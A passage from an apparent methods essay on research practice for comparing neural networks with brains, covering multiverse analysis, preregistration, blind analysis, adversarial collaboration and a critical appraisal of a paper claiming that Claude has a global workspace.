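### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Results can also vary when nobody is searching for a significant one. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 independent teams the same fMRI data from 108 people making decisions about risk. The organisers had fixed nine yes-or-no hypotheses beforehand, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to some feature of the task.

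No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably. They varied even among teams whose statistical maps, which give a value for every voxel, were highly correlated at intermediate stages of the analysis. This can happen because a yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 3.1, two teams with nearly the same map will give different answers when the strongest voxel in the region is 3.2 for one and 3.0 for the other.

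When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' results, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. So the scans did contain a stable signal, some of which was lost in the yes-or-no answers. But researchers in the field who traded on those answers in prediction markets overestimated how likely significant findings were, even when they knew the dataset.

A study that compares a network with existing scans inherits one set of these processing choices and then adds its own. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical fMRI analyses on data from 1,080 people. They released the results of five comparisons involving movement, for each person and for 1,000 groups of 50. Researchers can use these to see how much the inherited choices matter, by checking whether a result changes more with the people or with the processing.

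### When the measure decides the winner

Analysis choices matter most when the candidates are nearly tied, and vision networks often are. In 2024 Conwell and colleagues published large controlled comparisons, which vary one property of a network, such as its architecture, while keeping others as similar as possible. According to Höfling and colleagues, the results showed that very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent effect. So if one architecture beats another by a small margin in a single analysis, the difference could easily be due to the choice of analysis.

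Höfling and colleagues found similar ties in their data. They repeatedly resampled their ten viewers to get a 95% confidence interval for the top network's average score, and counted any network whose average fell inside it as equivalent. Most regions had several equivalent networks. The best networks overall differed in training data, training task and architecture.

Changing the similarity measure can also reorder the networks, and Höfling and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024) as evidence of this. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review on the forum LessWrong, cites the same work and concludes that findings from any single measure are very fragile. Ahlert and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, compared networks' scores on Brain-Score and other tests of human likeness. Correlations between neural and behavioural scores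 were low, and some were negative, so choosing networks for their neural scores could mean choosing ones that behave less like people.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on the measure. Earlier Brain-Score results suggested that networks match the brain better as they get more accurate at recognising objects, with the improvement levelling off among the most accurate. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared 43 networks and found that the more accurate ones matched the brain less well. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's activations that best separated the two and measured each image's position along it. They did the same with neural recordings from two macaques, then correlated the positions. The correlation is high when the cars that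 fall closer to the planes in a monkey's recordings also do so in the network's activations.

The two monkeys correlated at 0.57 with each other, while the networks correlated at 0.29 with the monkeys on average. More accurate networks tended to have lower correlations with the monkeys (r = −0.70). This doesn't directly contradict the Brain-Score results, because a regression can use anything in a layer that predicts the neurons, while this measure depends only on what helps to separate the categories. Qian and colleagues also used each network's next-to-last layer instead of its best-matching one. If that layer is more specialised in highly accurate networks, the choice of layer may explain part of the trend.

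Researchers can justify their choice of measure on grounds that don't depend on which network scores best. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compares 19 vision models under several measures and checks whether each measure separates trained networks from untrained ones and reflects differences in behaviour. The measures differ on both tests. Researchers can also combine measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* reports that a combination recovered the known organisation of the brain better than single measures did.

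### Showing every result

Multiverse analysis means running and reporting every defensible version of an analysis. A common plot shows one dot for each analysis, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, with marks under each dot for the options used. If all the high scores have the same mark, the result depends on that option.

With 1,152 analyses, such a plot gets crowded, and a table of the most important choices may be easier to read. Each cell in the invented example below covers 96 analyses (24 layers, two pooling rules and two preprocessing rules) and gives the number in which the trained model matched the brain significantly better than an untrained one.

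| Measure | Region A | Region B | Region C | Region D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 90 | 88 | 91 | 85 |
| RSA | 62 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| CKA | 58 | 10 | 11 | 6 |

A researcher could report only the top row and truthfully write that the model matched all four regions. Reporting only the total, that 529 of the 1,152 analyses (46%) were significant, would make the evidence sound evenly mixed. The full table shows that training helps the model predict all four regions, but it gives good evidence of shared geometry only in region A. RSA and CKA give similar numbers, but the two measures are so closely related that their agreement adds little evidence.

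The researcher can also test the table as a whole by repeatedly shuffling the stimuli, rerunning every analysis and counting how often 529 or more come out significant. The average count across shuffles should be about 58, but because false positives occur in clusters, the researcher can judge how unusual 529 is only by comparing it with the shuffled counts.

### Good and bad analyses in the same table

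Critics object that a multiverse gives bad analyses the same weight as good ones. If half of the 1,152 analyses used a measure that can't detect the match, a real effect would look fragile. But if the researcher had split neighbouring sentences between training and test sets, every regression in the table would share that error, and the top row would look robust because of it. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that a multiverse analysis treats all its versions as correct. The paper develops ways to combine the results of such analyses and applies them to maps from 55 of the 70 teams.

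The usual reply is that only defensible analyses belong in a multiverse, and researchers can often identify the indefensible ones before they see any results. Standard CKA with 100 stimuli and 1,000 units fails on random data, so researchers should leave it out or use the debiased version. They should also leave out any measure that can't identify the right network in a simulation. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the disagreement between teams to three avoidable pitfalls, so that part reflects mistakes rather than a choice between equally good methods.

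This reply works for a multiverse that shows which options lead to which results, because a reader who distrusts CKA can ignore that row. It doesn't justify the overall percentage, which anyone can change by adding near-duplicate analyses, such as ten slightly different cut-offs for noisy voxels. A majority also doesn't settle the matter when the analyses answer different questions. In the example, a claim about geometry should depend on the RSA and CKA rows, however well the regressions do.

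### Flexible theories

A researcher can run a single analysis, report it in full and still have too much freedom to interpret the result if the theory is vague. Suppose a theory claims only that a network "plans" in the two-step task. If activity tracks the planets' values before the network chooses a ship, the researcher can call it planning. If the activity appears only after the choice, the researcher can say the network is evaluating its plan. If it never appears, the researcher can say training may have turned the plan into a habit.

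If a theory allows all three results equally, each has a probability of one third under that theory. If any trained network would also produce each result a third of the time, the finding doesn't change the odds that the theory fits. Now suppose the theory predicts activity before the choice with a probability of 0.9, and each of the other two results with a probability of 0.05. Finding activity before the choice would multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.7, and finding either of the others would multiply them by about 0.15.

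The maximum-score test can't correct for a vague theory, because nobody can list the interpretations a researcher would have invented for results that didn't occur. Researchers can limit their freedom to invent interpretations only by committing to one in advance.

The idea that networks resemble the brain because both have to recognise objects can be made to fit opposite results. A match that improves with accuracy seems to support it. But supporters can also explain the worsening match that Qian and colleagues found, by saying that the most accurate networks have come to use strategies that people don't. That may be true, and Linsley and Serre have argued for something similar. To test this explanation, supporters would need to predict the level of accuracy beyond which the match declines, then check the prediction on networks they haven't yet compared with a brain.

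## Preregistration, blind analysis and adversarial collaboration

Researchers can commit to an analysis and an interpretation through preregistration, which means making a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before they see the results. They usually file the record on a public website such as the Open Science Framework, follow the plan as closely as they can and report any changes. A researcher who registered one of the 1,152 analyses in the earlier example could still run the others, but readers would know which one was the planned test.

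In medicine and psychology, researchers usually register a study before the data exist. But published language models and many sets of brain recordings are already available, so a researcher can run the whole analysis in an afternoon at almost no cost, see the result and then register it as a prediction. The time stamp shows when the researcher wrote the plan, but it doesn't show whether they already knew the result.

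### Registering a test of a network that already exists

The way round this is to confirm the result on material nobody could have examined before the registration, such as stimuli that don't exist yet or a model its developer hasn't released. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Explore freely on one model and one set of stimuli, and keep a log of everything you try.
2. Freeze the code. Run it on a case with a known answer, then record the exact versions of the code and the model.
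3. Register the prediction, the analysis and the result that would count against the theory.
4. Generate new stimuli with a random seed that nobody could have known at registration, such as the winning numbers of a lottery on a later date.
5. Run the frozen code once on the new stimuli, then on other checkpoints and model families, and report every result.

The lottery numbers stop a researcher from generating 20 sets of stimuli and keeping the one that supports the claim. Testing other model families shows whether the finding is specific to one network. Testing neighbouring checkpoints from one training run gives weaker confirmation because they are nearly the same network.

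Researchers can also register predictions about comparisons between existing models, as long as they haven't made those comparisons yet. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts a prediction as frozen only if the researchers calculated it from each new model separately, before they scored any of the new models against another.

The decision rule has to specify how many confirmatory tests must succeed. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models treat new words, registered the prediction that an effect would be significant in all nine combinations of training settings. Nine independent tests that each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would all succeed only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The study also registered a separate hypothesis that no combination would show the opposite effect, which must be true if the first prediction holds. Readers should therefore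 check whether registered predictions overlap before counting the successes.

### A sample registration

Suppose a researcher's exploratory work suggests that Google's model Gemma plans in the two-step task. The researcher has found a direction in Gemma's activations that seems to represent how often each ship reaches each planet. When the researcher patches along that direction from a game with one set of chances into a game with the other, Gemma's choice of ship changes. A short registration might look like this.

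| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gemma uses the chances of reaching each planet when it chooses a ship. |
| Models | google/gemma-4-31B-it, revision 842da37. Also the first open-weight chat model with 20 to 40 billion weights that each of two other named developers releases in the six months after registration. |
| Layer | The layer halfway through the network, at the last token before the answer. No other layer counts. |
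| Stimuli | Up to 1,000 new pairs of games about ferries and islands. The games in a pair differ only in which ferry usually reaches the better island. We use the first 400 pairs in which the model's choice probabilities differ by at least 0.2. |
| Measure | The share of that difference that the patch reproduces, averaged over pairs. The frozen code finds the direction for each model from the old spaceship games. |
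| Null models | A patch of equal size along a direction for the ferries' colours, and a patch along a direction found with shuffled labels. |
| Positive control | Patching the whole layer must reproduce at least 80% of the difference. Otherwise the test is uninformative and we claim no support. |
| Smallest effect of interest | An advantage of 0.20 over each null model. |
| Support for the claim | The 95% confidence interval for the advantage lies wholly above 0.20 for both null models, and accuracy at recalling the last choice falls by no more than five percentage points. |
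| Result against the claim | The interval lies wholly below 0.20 for either null model, or fewer than 400 of the 1,000 pairs qualify. |
| Anything else | Inconclusive. We will report all other layers and measures as exploratory. |

If the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.8 across pairs, the interval will extend about 1.96 × 0.8 ÷ √400, or 0.08, either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.35 for both null models would support the claim, provided recall held up. An estimate of 0.08 for either would count against it, and 0.22 would be inconclusive. For each null model, the interval would clear the threshold about 96% of the time if the true advantage were 0.35, but only about 24% of the time if it were 0.25. Detecting effects that small reliably would require more games.

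The rule about 400 qualifying pairs matters because a network that acts from habit would ignore the change in the chances, so its two choice probabilities would hardly differ. If the researcher excluded such pairs, the analysis would lose the clearest evidence against planning.

### What researchers have registered so far

Researchers in language technology were slow to adopt preregistration. For *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, only two of which shared a registration of their own. They proposed questions for researchers to answer beforehand, including what they are assuming, how they will split the data and, if they plan to examine a system's errors, which errors they expect.

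*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests registering a study in two stages. Before training a model, researchers record the question, data, measure of success and baselines. Before testing it, they record the final model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already accessed the test data. The first stage matters because how the problem is defined can determine how impressive the results look. In earlier work on social media, models predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times with close to 100% accuracy, because few posts are shared that often. Models that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variance.

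Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The form influenced the students' work. One had registered a way of filling in missing answers and came to prefer another, but kept to the plan. However, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three students described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. Two of those three thought they could keep updating the registration.

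Some studies of networks' internals are now registered, though many of their records are informal. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, states that its registrations are local files with time stamps and hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Whoever controls such files could replace them, so a public registry gives readers better evidence. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by when the researchers fixed its rules, and separates registered tests from later analyses whose rules they wrote down before running them.

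*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that several predictions about how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or" failed, and that none of the four registered remedies passed its preliminary tests. It also discloses that the researchers replaced a planned statistical model because they had no software to fit it.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows what a registration can and can't do. Sion gave Gemma small maps written as text, asked it to choose between two routes, and tested whether its activations just before the answer represented the route it was about to reject. A probe had to pick the second stop on that route from six candidates, and a pair of related maps counted as a success only if the probe got both right. The registered rule required the probe to beat four baselines on at least 180 pairs of new maps.

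Sion opened the sealed test once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% (1/36) expected from guessing. A baseline that used only features of the text and Gemma's choice succeeded on 19.5%. Scores on the practice maps had been similar, and Sion had left the rule unchanged.

The hypothesis failed, but the test revealed little about Gemma. Sion later found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so it could easily have missed the rejected route. A registered positive control would have caught this. For a redesigned task, Sion required the probe to identify the first stop on the chosen route at least 80% of the time. The probe first scored 39.9%, so Sion classed its result on the rejected route as inconclusive. With more training data, it scored 88.6%. In the condition that best ruled out other clues, it identified the rejected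 route's continuation 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50% (p = 0.18). Sion treats this result as exploratory.

Before collecting the activations, Sion caught two other errors that could have produced false successes. In all 300 pilot maps for the first study, the correct answer was the stop with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without representing any route. In the redesigned task, the correct answer switched between the two maps in each pair. A probe that always gives the two maps opposite answers, but assigns them at random, gets both right half the time, not the 25% Sion had first assumed for guessing.

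Registered comparisons between models and brains seem to be rarer. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the medical database PubMed, in December 2026, turned up only one with a plan on a public registry, though they could easily have missed others. It is the experiment with swapped sentence roles, which Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) have now published in *eLife* as *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They had registered the predictions described earlier and which five transformers they would average. They made no prediction for the graph and hadn't planned to ask GPT-4 for ratings, so readers can treat those results as exploratory.

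### Hiding the answer from the analyst

In a blind analysis, researchers make all their choices while the answer is hidden from them. Hofman and colleagues did a version of this by sending the students practice data with the outcome columns shuffled. The students could see how the answers to each question were distributed, but not which questions predicted depression.

When researchers compare a network with brain recordings, a colleague could shuffle which recordings belong to which passages and keep the original order secret. The analysts would then decide which voxels to exclude, how to process the recordings and which measure to use. After that, the colleague would restore the order and the analysts would run the analysis once. The analysts can't tell from shuffled recordings whether their analysis would detect a real match, so the colleague should also give them a copy with an artificial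 signal of known strength added. Raters can label features blind in the same way.

The key is safest with someone outside the team. Sion's seal consisted of authorisations and an access log, and Sion points out that it wouldn't have stopped an administrator.

Competitions can hide the test answers from everyone who enters. For the Algonauts 2025 challenge, teams trained models on about 65 hours of fMRI recordings from four people watching the sitcom *Friends* and four films. According to *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), the organisers withheld the brain responses to the six other films used in the final test and allowed up to ten submissions. Since the test films weren't in the training data, a model couldn't score well by training on moments next to the test moments, as models had when researchers shuffled sentences from the same passage into both training and test data.

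In the Algonauts 2025 competition, the winning model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.215 with the brain recordings, and the fourth-placed model's had 0.209. Scotti and Tripathy, whose team came fourth, write in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) that architecture hardly mattered and that the ranking depended on how each team averaged the predictions of many models. The top two teams used transformers, the third used recurrent networks, and the fourth used a model that was entirely linear apart from the pretrained networks that supplied its inputs. Scotti and Tripathy say that with one more hour, their team would have submitted an entry good enough for second place.

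The hidden test is therefore good evidence that these models can predict responses to unfamiliar films, but the ranking gives almost no evidence about which architecture is more like the brain. The training and test recordings came from the same four people, so the scores don't show how well the models would predict other people's responses.

### Publication bias

Registration doesn't help much if journals reject the studies that find no match. Suppose 100 teams each test for a match that doesn't exist. About five will get a significant result by chance. If journals publish all five and one in ten of the other 95 studies, readers will see about 15 papers, a third of them reporting a match.

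Bowers and colleagues argue that reviewers in this field prefer findings of similarity between networks and people to findings of difference. They quote reviewers and editors who said that a paper refuting a strong claim of similarity must also offer a "solution", meaning a model that does resemble people. In a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Bowers adds that more than a dozen studies have used the success of language models to argue that children don't need innate knowledge of language. In his view, none tested this claim severely. For example, some of the models had learned from far more text than a child ever hears, yet leading journals published the studies.

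This evidence comes mostly from researchers describing their own rejections, and a paper can be rejected for several reasons. Papers that report differences also get published, including Bowers's critique of vision models and the *eLife* study. A stronger test would be to send reviewers the same methods with opposite results and compare their recommendations. Still, the quoted comments are direct evidence that some reviewers treat a well-supported difference as an incomplete result.

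The Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail reverses this incentive. Entrants could still overfit by trying hundreds of tests and submitting the one on which models score worst. The organisers could guard against this by rerunning each winning test with new stimuli and checking that people still pass it.

Registered reports deal with publication bias more directly. A journal reviews the plan before the study begins and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can also catch design faults, such as the missing positive control in Sion's first test, while there is still time to fix them. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language-technology journal that offered this. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that some people use "preregistration"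 only for plans that reviewers have approved, so readers should check how a paper uses the word. Review could take so long that the model is out of date before the study starts, but researchers can run the same frozen code on the model's successor.

### Two theories of consciousness and one experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Cogitate, a prominent example, tested two theories of consciousness. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

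According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity store makes it available to many specialised processes. In the neural version of the theory, this happens in a sudden burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's advocates think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the cortex.

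The experiment included 256 people. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had MEG scans, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, and watched for a few target images. Each image showed a front or side view and lasted 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The images were easy to see, so a theory's advocates couldn't blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

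Advocates helped write the predictions but took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For fMRI and MEG, the neutral researchers refined their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest. There were too few patients with electrodes to split their data in this way.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Chiefly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
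| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded only when the image appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The registered measure supported neither prediction |

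The missing second ignition was the main challenge to the workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded in the predicted way at both the start and the end of an image, although the same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere. The main challenge to integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex. The theory passed the test about duration, but the criteria were lenient, because lasting information about one feature was enough. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

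After the registered measure of synchronisation failed, the researchers tried another, based on the strength of signals instead of their timing. This second measure linked the prefrontal cortex to the face and object areas in the electrode recordings, at about the time the workspace theory predicts. Ferrante and colleagues call this result exploratory. An advocate of the theory working without a registration could have published it as a confirmed prediction.

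The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and the advocates wrote their own interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, but argues that the larger lesson concerns what researchers can measure. Ferrante and colleagues tested predictions about where and when brain activity should occur, because the theories' computational cores are hard to test directly. Advocates could therefore keep a theory's core and change where it predicts the activity. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice. Ferrante and colleagues say that animal studies can complement their own, which did not record from single neurons.

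Disputes about networks would take much less effort to settle this way. If Centaur's creators and critics, who measured exploration differently, agreed beforehand on a measure and a passing score, either side could run the test in a day.

### Vague theories and lost discoveries

Szollosi and colleagues objected in 2020 that preregistration makes research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve theories. Van Miltenburg and colleagues take this objection seriously, because much of language technology consists of effects nobody can explain yet. If "planning" has no clear definition, a researcher can preregister an arbitrary test for it, get a positive result, and learn very little.

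Registration can show that a theory is missing, though it can't supply one. A researcher who can't say what result would count against a claim isn't ready to test it. In Cogitate, the advocates had to commit to particular brain areas and to time windows of a fraction of a second. The results then raised a specific problem for the workspace theory, since people's experience clearly changes when an image disappears.

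Registration also doesn't prevent fraud. Someone could file several contradictory plans and reveal only the successful one, or register a study they have already run. Both are especially easy when a study takes only an afternoon, which is another reason to confirm results on stimuli or models that didn't exist at registration.

The other common worry is that registration discourages exploration. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken wrote of their own work, "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." Sion's project partly supports them, since the unregistered follow-up explained why the registered test had failed. But registration doesn't forbid such work, as *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out. Gelman and Loken recommend following up a discovery with a registered replication when new data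 can feasibly be collected.

Researchers can nearly always collect new data from networks. Sion's whole series cost about four dollars in rented computing. Even so, Sion decided against a sealed test of the redesigned task, because 600 new families of maps would have given it only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the exploratory data.

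## A worked appraisal of the global workspace claim

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models contain a global workspace. They did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could read and change any activation in the network, which nobody can do with a brain, so they relied mainly on interventions. They claim that a small part of Claude's activity plays the role that global workspace theory gives to conscious information in people, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

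Anthropic also published three invited commentaries under the title *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. Another is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models.

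### What the theory requires

Butlin and colleagues break global workspace theory into four conditions. The system must have many specialised modules that work in parallel. These modules must connect to a workspace with limited capacity, so information has to be selected for entry. Whatever enters the workspace must go out to all the modules. The workspace's current contents must also influence what enters next, which lets the system work through a task in steps. Dehaene and Naccache's version also requires all-or-none ignition.

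Gurnee and colleagues tested a different list of properties, looking for representations that the model can report, call up on request, use in silent reasoning, and reuse for many purposes, but doesn't need for routine processing. Much of this list also follows from a simpler theory. A network that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. If many later circuits need the same result, it's efficient to store it in one consistent format. Nanda makes this argument without relying on workspace theory, and calls the store a "working memory".

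The working-memory theory predicts that researchers can read the intermediate results, and that changing one will change the answer. It doesn't predict competition for a few places, all-or-none entry, or a store that coordinates separate modules. Evidence of these three features would most strongly support the workspace claim over the working-memory theory.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

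At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The Jacobian lens estimates which tokens an activation in an earlier layer tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

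J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) ÷ ∂h(layer ℓ, token t)

where h is the residual stream and t′ is either token t or a later one. They averaged over tokens and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the list and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" was the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens, an older method that leaves out J and applies W directly, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

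The method depends on averaging. Suppose that nudging an activation in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every text, while nudging it in another raises the score by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. Both directions affect the output equally strongly in any one text, but the lens gives the second an average effect of zero.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so combining enough vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of patterns that can be made by adding positive amounts of at most k vectors. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and mostly keep it at 25 or below. An activation's J-space part is the closest such pattern to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that pattern.

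In most of the interventions, the researchers swapped two concepts. If an activation has 3 units along "spider" and 0.2 along "ant", the swap gives it 0.2 along "spider" and 3 along "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### What the definition guarantees

The definition guarantees some link between the J-space and verbal report, but other activity representing the same concept might have affected reports just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's average activation when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of its variance.

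The researchers then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped that sport for another in three ways, keeping the changes the same size. Swapping the J-lens vectors put the new sport among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space parts did so in 59%, and swapping the remainders did so in 5%. When the researchers held the concept's J-lens values fixed, so that the remainder couldn't act through them, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

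The remainder is a much better comparison than a random direction because it carries information about the same concept. The definition made the J-space part likely to outperform the remainder, but it didn't guarantee such a large difference. The other four properties are more informative because reportability doesn't guarantee them.

### Control on request

The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it wrote "crookedly", "orange" was the lens's top word across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared in the lens.

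However, an appendix includes a stricter comparison. For categories and arithmetic, merely mentioning the target in the prompt put it in the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference. Most of the apparent control could therefore be priming. The best evidence for control is that the target appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task.

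### Silent reasoning

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% each with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" vector already contained some "eight", so that the animal swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

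The researchers also looked for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of these averages changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the relevant J-lens values were held fixed. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the lens isn't defined in terms of unspoken steps and the remainder used for comparison represents the same concept.

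### Reuse for different purposes

If a workspace makes "France" available to many processes, changing it once should change every answer that depends on it. When the researchers swapped France for China, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

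Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the failures with numbers may occur because the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form the lens can't read. Either explanation could be true, but together they can account for nearly any failed swap without counting it against the theory. A researcher could make the test stricter by predicting which new concepts will fail and which explanation applies to each.

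### Routine processing

Another claim of the theory is that routine processing doesn't need the workspace. The researchers gave Claude eight passages without naming their language and, in the J-space, swapped that language for another. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

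The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so differences in how often the concept was present can't explain the result. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The activations for the passage still represented Spanish, and the model could have used those to continue the text. The experiment shows that report and continuation rely on different activity, but it doesn't show that continuation never uses the J-space.

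Another experiment used the number of characters in a line, which a model needs in order to break lines in the right place. When Claude continued a text, its line breaks were about right, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on line breaks, which is unsurprising because the lens showed no numbers there to swap. It is more interesting that the model used a count that didn't appear in the lens until someone asked for it.

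Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Across 14 tasks, the ablation hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammar judgements or finding an answer in a text. It badly damaged translation, summaries, analogies, code-breaking and sonnets.

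The type of answer could explain part of this pattern. Most of the unaffected tasks require the model to choose an option or copy some words, while most of the damaged ones require it to write its own answer. The ablation damaged performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that also covers a lot of factual knowledge. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions in both formats. The paper already includes a better comparison, which uses the same school maths problems in two conditions. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results the model hasn't written down.

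### Does the lens select influential directions?

In workspace theory, the workspace broadcasts its contents widely. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of each layer that processes tokens separately amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They also tested attention heads, which move information between tokens. When the researchers ablated the 1% of heads that passed on J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after ablating random heads.

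They then added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Ablating the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads didn't reduce it.

Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens may find influential directions because it selects for them. A direction that affects many future outputs must also have large effects inside the network. J-lens vectors could therefore be influential for many different reasons, without belonging to a single system.

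The mathematics of the lens supports this concern. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the weight the averaged Jacobian gives to a direction is

average size of its effect × consistency across later tokens × consistency across texts

Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 but consistencies of only 0.5 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.4 (4 × 0.5 × 0.2). A direction with an average effect of 1 and consistencies of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, about twice as much. The lens therefore gives more weight to steady information, such as a text's topic, than to information that changes with every word, such as grammar.

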